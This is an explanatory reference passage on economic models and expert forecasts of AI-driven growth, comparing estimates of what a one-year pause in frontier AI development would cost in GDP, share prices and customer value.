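Jones and Tonetti modeled future growth as machines take over both production and research. If automation continues much as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then, but the result means that growth keeps accelerating under these assumptions.

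Automation starts out more than twice as fast in the second future. Machines at first take over 4 percent of the remaining tasks per year, compared with 1.7 percent in the slow future. Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback from automation to research and back with a number they call Φ:

Φ ≈ (growth of workers' productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is clearly above 1. Φ is about 1 in the slow future and 2 in the fast one. Even when Φ is 2, weak links delay the explosion. It comes 23 years after the 2020 starting point in a simplified version of the model, and after about 40 years in the full model.

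The numbers are preliminary, and other versions of the paper give different ones. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor considers even that too low and expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links is the main reason economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do.

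### Automating the bottlenecks

But AI may also learn to do the slow tasks. In the drug example, making half of the work instant doubles the number of drugs, making 90 percent instant raises it tenfold, and making 99 percent instant raises it a hundredfold. Because automating the last tasks increases output the most, steady progress in automation can produce little growth for a long time and then a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think that weak links will probably delay explosive growth rather than prevent it.

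Jones and Tonetti largely agree. In their model, growth explodes once machines can do everything, but falls to a low rate if 3 percent of tasks always require people. They expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. The dispute is mostly about how long such tasks will require people and how much they will matter.

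Output could still rise a lot even if some tasks could never be automated. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if a quarter of tasks always required people and σ were only one third, automating the rest would raise output eightfold. Over eight years, that would mean growth of about 30 percent a year. Physical limits also look distant, since the world could use about a thousand times as much energy before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Building factories and power stations fast enough may be harder. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years, half the rate that explosive growth requires.

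So far, the evidence from research fits the weak-links model better than models that predict explosive growth. AlphaFold takes hours to predict protein structures that used to take months to work out, but AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that regulators were not approving drugs any faster. Patents per American researcher showed no clear rise either. These statistics lag discoveries by years, so they would miss a speedup that began in 2026. METR thinks Anthropic's progress in AI research has doubled in speed. AI research needs no clinical trials and may be one of the first fields to escape its bottlenecks.

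### What extra income is worth

Growth of 18 or 30 percent a year would soon make people very rich, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) takes this into account when weighing AI's benefits against the danger that it kills everyone. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. A planner chooses how many years to run AI before switching it off for good.

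At today's income, Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption loses its value while survival does not. The planner should stop when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / risk = 10

How long the planner runs AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (log utility), the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, according to a summary by Markus Academy (2025), a series of online economics talks.

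| What each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the one before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With a risk of 2 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk would be 5. That is below the value of life even at today's income, so the planner would never switch AI on.

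The same three assumptions give very different costs for a pause, depending on how the loss is measured. Suppose output would grow by 18 percent a year from now on, as in Korinek and Suh's model after full automation, and a pause holds growth to 2 percent for one year. Output is about 14 percent lower in every later year than without the pause. The total loss in dollars has no limit, even after discounting, because the economy grows faster than any ordinary discount rate.

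The loss of wellbeing is limited, at least if people discount future wellbeing by 2 percent a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the pause reduces wellbeing by as much as losing about seven years' income at today's value. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the loss is equivalent to about 0.8 years' income, and if it adds a quarter as much, about 0.4 years'. Estimates of the loss can therefore differ by a factor of 18 even when they assume the same growth.

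These figures also depend on the assumption that everyone shares the gains equally. In Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios, wages collapse and most income goes to the owners of machines. Slowing automation could then leave workers much better off, although the economy would lose a growing share of its output.

### Longer lives

Better medicine, by contrast, would make people willing to accept more risk from AI. A tenth television adds little to a rich person's life, but another year of good health may add as much as it would to anyone else's. In a version of Jones's model where extra income quickly loses its value, people would accept a 4 percent risk of extinction in return for fast growth alone. If AI also cut death rates in half, they would accept 25 percent or more, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford.

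Suppose AI would cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, and a pause delays this by a year. Gilson (2026), in an article about Jones's work, notes that American regulators generally value a life at $10 million and that GDP per person is about $86,000. The extra deaths would then cost roughly 0.005 × $10 million, or $50,000 per person, which is more than half of annual GDP per person. The true cost would be lower because most people who die are old and have fewer years left, but it would still be large compared with most of the losses in this reference so far.

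By the same arithmetic, a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point would save as many lives on average as would be lost to the delay, before counting future generations. In Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing AI's risks averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't help.

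A later extension of Jones's model adds the option of a pause before AI comes into use. It assumes growth of 2 percent without AI and 30 percent with it, and an extinction risk of 1 percent for each year of AI use. A six-month pause that permanently cuts that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth lowers the value of the future in most of the cases considered, typically by a few tenths of a percent, but raises it by 3.3 percent in the most favourable case.

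The extension also calculates the best length for a pause if each year of waiting makes AI about 10 percent safer. The original results included pauses of five and 13 years, but no pause when extra income quickly loses its value. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had stopped at a local optimum, a choice that beats similar ones but may not be the best. The corrected results include a pause in some of the cases where the original had none. That makes more sense, since people lose least by giving up growth when extra income is worth little to them.

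Even the corrected results depend on the extension's assumption about how much safer a pause makes AI. The extension also models a delay in using advanced AI, whereas the reference pause leaves existing models in use.

### The tests

In these growth models, unlike in most of the earlier projections, nearly all of the gain depends on AI that does not exist yet. Estimating a pause's cost requires gains of this kind. The dependence share is close to 1 because no current AI system can do nearly every job. The growth models also cover the whole economy. The table shows what the United States would lose if a pause held growth to 2 percent for one year, assuming annual output of $30 trillion at the time.

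| Source of the growth rate | Growth with AI | Loss in the first year | Shortfall in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, fast future in 2040 | 9.6% | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| Potlogea and Ho, with obstacles | 12% | $3.0 trillion | 9% |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | 18% | $4.8 trillion | 14% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | $8.4 trillion | 22% |

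In Jones and Tonetti's slow future, a pause would cost much less. By the delay rule, a one-year delay in reaching the 13 percent gain they project for 2060 would cost 13 percent of a year's GDP, or $3.9 trillion, spread over more than three decades. Even that figure treats the whole gain as dependent on better AI models, although some of it comes from other machines.

None of the models has much evidence for its most important numbers. *GATE* acknowledges that there is very little data on how easily AI can replace human work or how much research speeds up when spending on it rises. Jones and Tonetti chose the computer industry as an example of fast automation, not as a forecast for other industries. The models can show what would follow if AI automated a given share of work, but not whether it will. A pause estimate that assumes 30 percent growth, as one published estimate does, therefore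 needs separate evidence that such growth is likely. Experts' forecasts are the most obvious place to look for it.

These figures also don't account for catching up after the pause, which could make the delay much shorter than a year, as in Gan's model. GATE lets users cap large training runs, so they could simulate a pause and see how much of the lost output the economy recovers.

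## Economists' forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Few economists expect the double-digit growth that some models of AI research produce. Karger and colleagues asked 560 people how fast the American economy would grow if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. The difference between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress is close to an estimate of what slower progress would cost, although the questions did not mention a pause.

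The panel consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest on AI policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less often cited and more often European than the group as a whole, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Giving more weight to the kinds of economists who were underrepresented barely changed the results.

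### Three versions of 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | At least as good as any human freelancer |
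| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast improvements to things like solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in months, weeks or days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Load one in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

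On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 16 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 13 percent.

These odds may already be out of date. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts, LEAP, answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent for the median economist in the main survey. The difference could reflect news about AI or just that the two surveys asked different people.

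### The growth forecasts

The table gives the median forecast of annual GDP growth. The overall forecast is the one people gave without assuming any scenario.

| Group and years | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
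| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is only slightly above the recent rate, but it is higher than eight of the nine forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Even if AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, the median economist expects growth below the roughly 4 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

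The median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent. For the typical AI expert, the same range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. The economists' lower limit is below their forecast for slow progress, partly because some of them thought rapid progress could cause unrest or put many people out of work.

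A few respondents considered much worse outcomes. One economist thought growth could reach 20 percent in the best case, but also saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050 and entered −100 percent as the low forecast. For someone with that view, a pause that made catastrophe less likely could raise expected output.

### What the experts disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the spread in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts.

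| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The last share is so small because economists' different probabilities for rapid progress have little effect on their overall growth forecasts. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 7 to 20 percent raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. By comparison, a quarter of economists forecast growth of 2.9 percent or less under rapid progress, and another quarter forecast 4.5 percent or more, a difference of at least 1.6 points.

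The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of them will happen as disagreement about economic effects. That probably matters little, because economists' growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A more serious problem is that people may have interpreted "rapid" differently. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond that description had no scenario to choose, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed the most extreme views in the industry.

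If they are right, better forecasts of AI capabilities won't settle what a pause would cost, because two economists can agree on what next year's models will be able to do and still give very different estimates.

### From the gap to a cost

The economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 can be turned into a cost for the reference pause as follows:

1. Growth is 3.3 percent under rapid progress and 2.0 percent under slow progress, so the gap is 1.3 percentage points.
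2. Suppose a pause replaces one year of rapid growth with one year of slow growth. A $30 trillion economy grows to $30.6 trillion instead of $30.99 trillion, so the loss in the first year is $390 billion.
3. If AI never catches up, growth returns to 3.3 percent but output stays about 1.3 percent lower. Over ten years the loss adds up to almost 13 percent of a year's GDP, or $3.8 trillion.
4. If the economy makes up all the lost ground in the following year, the loss stays at $390 billion.

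If AI progress partly catches up after a pause, the loss falls in between. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause delayed the last milestone by only about five months. If the later shortfall shrank in the same proportion, the ten-year loss would be about $1.8 trillion.

The result also depends on whose forecasts go into the calculation.

| Forecast | Gap | Loss in the first year | Loss over ten years without catching up |
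|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP economists, 2025–2029 | 0.7 points | $210 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 1.3 points | $390 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 1.5 points | $450 billion | $4.3 trillion |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 1.4 points | $420 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 2.7 points | $810 billion | $7.7 trillion |

These figures all assume that AI would otherwise progress rapidly, which economists consider unlikely. For someone who doesn't know which scenario is coming, the overall forecast of 2.5 percent is a better starting point. It reduces the gap to half a percentage point and the loss to $150 billion in the first year, or about $1.5 trillion over ten years if the economy doesn't catch up.

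The typical economist gave a 10 percent chance that, under rapid AI progress, growth would be 7 percent or more in the late 2040s. Cutting growth from 7 percent to 2 percent for a year would cost $1.5 trillion that year and leave output almost 5 percent lower afterwards.

The typical household would lose less than the GDP figures suggest. The economists' median forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be about 40 percent larger under rapid progress than under slow progress, assuming growth changes steadily between the two forecast periods. But they expect the median household's income to be only 9 percent higher ($100,000 instead of about $92,000). One reason is that they expect workers to receive 45 percent of output under rapid progress, compared with 52 percent under slow progress. By the delay rule, reaching the higher income a year later would cost the median household about $8,000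 in total, spread over decades. The economists also expect people to be slightly less satisfied with their lives under rapid progress (6.5 out of 10 instead of 6.7).

### Why a pause is not the slow scenario

Karger and colleagues warn that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap between their scenarios does not isolate AI's effect. They make this point about how many people will be in the labour force, but it applies equally to growth.

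If AI progress is slow until 2030 even though companies are trying as hard as they can, that is a sign that AI is harder to improve than many people thought, and forecasters have good reason to expect less from it in the 2040s as well. They could not draw the same conclusion if progress stopped because of a pause.

The forecasts fit this explanation. The gap is slightly larger for 2045–2049 than for 2025–2029, so the economy in the slow scenario is still falling further behind after 20 years. A single lost year seems unlikely to cause that. Some economists expected the scenarios to converge. One wrote that AI would probably reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, and another that the state of AI in 2030 has very little bearing on its state in 2050.

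Under rapid progress, a one-year pause would leave AI at the end of 2030 about where it would otherwise have been at the end of 2029, or further along if companies caught up. That could still be far beyond the slow scenario. The 40 percent difference in the size of the economy in 2050 is therefore the cost of permanently slower progress and shouldn't be used as the cost of a one-year pause.

The 1.3-point gap could also be too small. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers only the years before 2030, when AI would not yet have reached that level. That forecast also includes 2025, which was nearly over when the survey began. If growth in 2025 was the same in every scenario, the gap would have to average about 1.6 points over the other four years, which would raise the first-year loss to about $490 billion.

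A larger problem is that Karger and colleagues did not ask about growth between 2030 and 2045. If AI reaches the rapid scenario's level in 2030 and firms take ten years to adopt it, most of the extra growth will come in those years. One economist pointed out that growth from 2045 to 2049 could be low because the boom had already ended.

### The slow scenario and today's models

In parts of the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is less capable than it was at the end of 2026. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in 2026 AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI in mathematics already looks more like the rapid scenario.

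In programming, today's models fall between the slow and moderate scenarios. They often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while in the slow scenario AI can do only about half of eight-hour freelance jobs. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, but on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a professional's work on fewer than half of the freelance projects.

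Success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who disagreed with the scenarios usually expected AI to improve faster at mental work and more slowly in robotics. The slow scenario may therefore be too pessimistic about software but realistic, or even optimistic, about robots.

Since existing models stay in use during the reference pause, the slow scenario is probably too low a starting point for most office work. Using the economists' moderate forecast of 2.6 percent reduces the gap from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The loss falls to $210 billion in the first year, or about $2 trillion over ten years if the economy does not catch up. This adjustment may be too large, because today's models do not meet all of the moderate scenario's conditions either.

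### Are the forecasts too modest?

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that firms adopt new technology slowly and unevenly. One noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with about 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024. Even under rapid progress, the median forecast was only 24 percent.

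Slow adoption also suggests that a pause would cost less, because firms could use the year to catch up on existing AI. Karger and colleagues report that economists also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. These matter less here because they could reduce growth in every scenario and would therefore mostly cancel out when we subtract the slow forecast from the rapid one.

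In July 2026 a different group of more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They called for more research and for new policies and institutions. The organisers were Cunningham, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal.

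The statement and the survey conflict less than they seem to. The signatories warned about what AI could do, while 3.5 percent is the median of a wide range of forecasts. People could sign without predicting fast growth. Acemoglu signed, even though he said that month that he would raise his estimate of a 0.66 percent gain only a little. His comment on the statement was about redirecting AI to benefit workers. Michael Spence, another laureate, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the effects are.

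Still, Korinek's comment challenges the economists' main argument. He said steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing this, but there is a good case for it. Factories had to rebuild their production lines to use electric motors, but an office can start using a new model the day it comes out. One economist in the survey also expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because most of its users need little new equipment.

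The survey may have encouraged cautious answers because its forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates. Karger and colleagues think some respondents may have stayed too close to those rates. However, LEAP's economists expected slightly less growth before 2030 under rapid progress than the main panel did, even though they thought rapid progress was more likely.

For the next few years, the economists' forecasts are probably a better guide than the statement, because even very capable AI takes time to change a whole economy. For the 2040s, their range of 1 to 7 percent is more informative than the median. The statement's phrase "larger than the Industrial Revolution" doesn't specify a growth rate, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of a pause.

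### The tests

Unlike most of the earlier projections, the survey compares different levels of AI capability, and its forecasts cover the whole economy. But the forecasts are opinions about cause and effect, not evidence of it. Karger and colleagues also did not ask how quickly AI would catch up after a delay, although some respondents' comments suggest they expected it to catch up.

The researchers asked directly about the effect of one policy to speed up AI. The government would spend an extra 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure, and issue permits for data centres and power plants faster. The median economist thought this would raise annual growth up to 2030 by 0.3 percentage points, less than a quarter of the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios. AI experts estimated 0.5 points and superforecasters 0.1.

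If a pause lowered growth by 0.3 points for one year, the loss would be $90 billion in the first year and about $900 billion over ten years if output never caught up. A pause would not simply reverse this programme, though, because it would stop companies from training stronger models, while the programme would add about $120 billion a year to an industry whose five largest investors already spent $448 billion in 2025. One economist also thought most of the programme's benefit would come from looser rules on energy and building, and a pause need not change those rules.

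## Two direct estimates of what a pause costs

Unlike the economists' survey, two models from 2026 estimate the effects of a pause directly. An investor modelled how a two-year halt would affect share prices and AI companies' revenue, and Gan modelled what an AI company's customers lose when it slows down for safety. Neither estimates the GDP loss that Charlie_Guthmann asked for, but each includes something the borrowed figures lack.

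### A two-year halt from 2028

The investor published the model on a personal blog in May 2026, to decide what to do with AI shares and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In the scenario, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency limits AI development during 2028 and 2029, and capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Spending on training falls by 90 percent at first, which makes computing cheaper and encourages people to use existing models more. After the pause, progress resumes under regulation at half the speed it would otherwise have had.

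In the investor's estimate, economic growth without a pause rises gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. The investor says this figure mostly reflects what markets would expect in 2028 and is not a considered forecast. Growth that fast would require the kind of automation that the growth models assume, and no group in the economists' survey had a median forecast anywhere near that rate.

The model predicts that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion. Frontier AI companies would lose 69 percent of their value, chipmakers 56 percent and the big cloud companies 34 percent. Shares unrelated to AI would fall by 12 percent because frightened investors would sell everything, but they would regain almost all of that within a year. By then the total loss would have shrunk by more than a third, to $12.7 trillion.

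### What happens after the pause

The model also projects the revenue of the fast-growing part of the AI industry. Without a pause, revenue rises from $930 billion in 2027 to $200 trillion in 2040, nearly seven times current US GDP. With the pause, it reaches $26 trillion. The difference has a present value of about $112 trillion.

Very little of that loss occurs during the pause. Companies lose $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2028 and 2029, out of a total of $543 trillion before discounting. About 70 percent of the total comes in the last three years, 2038 to 2040.

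The investor's figures let us separate two causes of the later losses. With the pause, revenue in 2029 is $1.22 trillion, which the industry would otherwise have reached about 17 months earlier. The last column shows that the loss would be much smaller if revenue then followed its old path 17 months late.

| Year | No pause | Pause, then half speed | Pause, then full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
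| 2029 | $2.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | $123 trillion |
| Total loss, 2028–2040 | – | $543 trillion | $269 trillion |

So about half of the lost revenue comes from the assumption that regulators keep progress slow for the following decade. By 2040, slow progress accounts for more than half of the yearly gap. The loss from slow progress doesn't belong in an estimate of what a temporary pause costs, because it is the cost of a permanent slow-down in Ord's sense.

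The remainder still depends on AI revenue growing more than two-hundredfold in 13 years. By the delay rule, delaying the no-pause path by exactly one year would lose the difference between 2040 and 2027 revenue, or about $200 trillion before discounting. If revenue reached only $2 trillion by 2040, the same delay would lose about $1 trillion.

The estimate also depends heavily on the discount rate. Reducing $543 trillion to $112 trillion requires a rate of roughly 16 to 18 percent a year. The implied loss in AI companies' market value is then given as $840 trillion, or 7.5 times the discounted lost revenue, although the entire S&P 500 is worth only $72 trillion in the model before the pause. The present value already includes revenue through 2040, so multiplying it by 7.5 appears to count future revenue twice. The predicted $20 trillion fall in share prices must come from a separate calculation.

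### How much the dependence share matters

The investor's model includes a number called training dependence, the fraction of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier training runs. This is nearly the same quantity as the dependence share s. The investor's central assumption is 0.5, the same guess used in many of the calculations above.

| Training dependence | Fall in the S&P 500 | Fall in cloud companies' shares |
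|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 34.1% |
| 0.8 | 31.2% | 38.9% |

Under the delay rule, halving s would halve the loss. Here, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the fall in the S&P 500 by only a fifth, partly because the fall includes the temporary panic, which would presumably happen whatever the true dependence share was.

The length of the pause matters even less. The index falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four. Shareholders in this model care more about whether governments regulate AI afterwards. The index falls by 24.5 percent if progress then runs at 75 percent of its normal speed, and by 30.3 percent if it runs at 30 percent.

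We can't estimate the cost of an extra year from a measure that changes so little between a one-year and a four-year pause, though these results could be reasonable predictions of how markets would behave.

### Why share prices and revenue are not GDP

A share price depends on expected profits, and some of those profits come at other people's expense. If a pause makes chips cheaper, chipmakers' shareholders lose money, but the companies that buy or rent the chips gain. Share prices also move with interest rates and investors' willingness to take risks. In the investor's scenario, interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without it, and the lower rate would by itself raise the value of many other assets.

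Revenue overstates an industry's contribution to GDP for a different reason. Suppose a chipmaker sells $40 of chips to a cloud company, which sells $70 of computing to an AI company, which sells $100 of services to a bank. The three companies have $210 of combined revenue but have added at most $100 to GDP. If the bank previously paid a software firm $90 for the same service, the economy's gain is even smaller. Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus.

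A fall in share prices can reduce GDP, since people who feel poorer spend less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate this effect. He found that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The first figure is small because he assumes that 75 percent of the extra investment is spent on imports.

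If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. In a $30 trillion economy, GDP would be about $150 billion lower than otherwise in the first year and $225 billion lower in the second. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, though he warns that the estimate comes from only one model.

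That estimate covers only spending, because the simulation leaves out AI's productivity gains, so it measures a different loss from the one in the delay rule. It also assumes that the data-centre boom ends, which the reference pause would not require. But it shows that shares could lose trillions of dollars in value while GDP falls by a few hundred billion.

### Gan's customers

Gan's model values what customers get from AI, which is closer to a benefit than a share price is. In the 18-month scenario described earlier, the AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The services that customers receive in a month are worth

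value = √(quality of the model × computing power serving customers)

The square root means that each extra chip is worth less than the one before, so four times as much computing power makes the services only twice as valuable. Gan assumes that quality rises tenfold over the period, which makes the same computing power about 3.2 times as valuable to customers. The cost of a policy is the percentage by which it reduces the total value of these services over two or five years, with later services discounted by 3 percent a year.

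The policies are all designed to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company. Gan studies a two-stage plan. The company first stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops stronger models at the pace it would have followed anyway.

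The second stage needs only a small share of the company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 50 for research on stronger AI models. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late it has 400 units, and the same 50 are only 12.5 percent of the total. Six months into the work it needs 100 units, the same as without the delay, but it now has 800. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends only on the computing power used for it and the quality of the company's current AI model. Both are the same at every point in the work as they would have been without the delay, so each AI model arrives exactly 12 months late.

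A company could instead put half of its larger supply of computing power into research again and catch up. If it repeats the old path, it gives up the chance to catch up but has a large amount of computing power to spare.

The cost depends on who gets the spare computing power. In the most cautious policy, safety research gets all of it. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including all the value from the first two years. Under this policy, both promises hold even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes in the main case.

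If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest policy of this kind costs 4.1 percent. Under this policy, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to research on stronger models, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to serving customers. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

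Both five-year figures look small partly because the company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, services over five years are worth 13.65 times those of the first two years, so 4.1 percent of the five-year total equals 56 percent of the first two years' total. If computing power grew more slowly, the early losses would be a larger share of the five-year total.

### Compute freed for customers

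Gan's policies cost customers more than the reference pause would, because customers have to give up their computing power to safety research for several months. A halt could instead give customers more computing power. One of the rules in the paper stops research for 12 months and gives customers all the computing power, raising their share from 45 to 100 percent.

The paper doesn't report how much customers lose under that rule, but the loss follows from its equations. If the halt comes at the start of the 18 months, customers get services worth about 28 percent more during the halt than they would have had without it, despite using an older model. They lose out later because better models arrive late, and the net loss is about 1.9 percent of five years' services. If customers had kept only their usual 45 percent during the halt, they would have lost about 14 percent in the first year and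 2.4 percent over five. The freed computing power therefore offsets nearly a quarter of the loss.

To turn these percentages into money, we need to know what AI services are worth. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that they are worth an average of 5 percent of GDP over the five years.

| Policy | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Loss in a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
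| Safety research gets all spare computing power | 100% | 13% | $975 billion |
| Cheapest policy that keeps both promises | 52% | 4.1% | $310 billion |
| One-year halt, customers keep their usual share | 33% | 2.4% | $180 billion |
| One-year halt, customers get all computing power | 26% | 1.9% | $140 billion |

It is unclear whether customers could use all the freed chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research and customers. The company also says that demand has usually exceeded what it could supply. But it warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit them. A data centre built for training might be an example.

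The offset could also be larger than in the table. Gan reports that in one frontier company's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing is for uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that computing power could switch to customers, they would have 3.7 times as much, and by Gan's formula the same model would give them about 1.9 times as much value. Some of those other uses would probably continue during a pause, so this is an upper estimate for companies like that one.

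Gan calls the scenario's numbers judgements, not estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the one year that a rival would need to catch up. Gan chose the square root and the tenfold rise in quality as illustrations. Other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far lower. A lower chance would change the benefit of slowing down, but not the cost to customers of a fixed-length halt.

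Gan's estimate that slowing down loses 4.1 percent of services also assumes that no catastrophe happens, whether or not the company slows down. Someone who accepted the 75 percent figure would expect customers to receive the later services only a quarter of the time if the company continued at full speed, and would conclude that slowing down gives customers more on average.

### Would growth stop without better models?

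The two models assume, rather than estimate, how much of AI's value requires better AI. A 2026 essay on an effective altruism forum argued that nearly all of it eventually will. According to the essay, AI able to replace human workers could make the economy grow ten times as fast, or more. AI would then produce most innovation and most improvements in living standards, so stopping AI would stop almost all growth. The essay makes this argument in reply to pause supporters, who often say that they favour growth and make an exception for one dangerous technology. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

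One commenter replied that growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year if AI's basic intelligence stayed at its 2027 level forever, because companies would keep adapting the technology, especially to robots. The commenter thought AI was already intelligent enough to do a fair amount of manual work and that the rest was ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making chips use less energy. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause by 2027.

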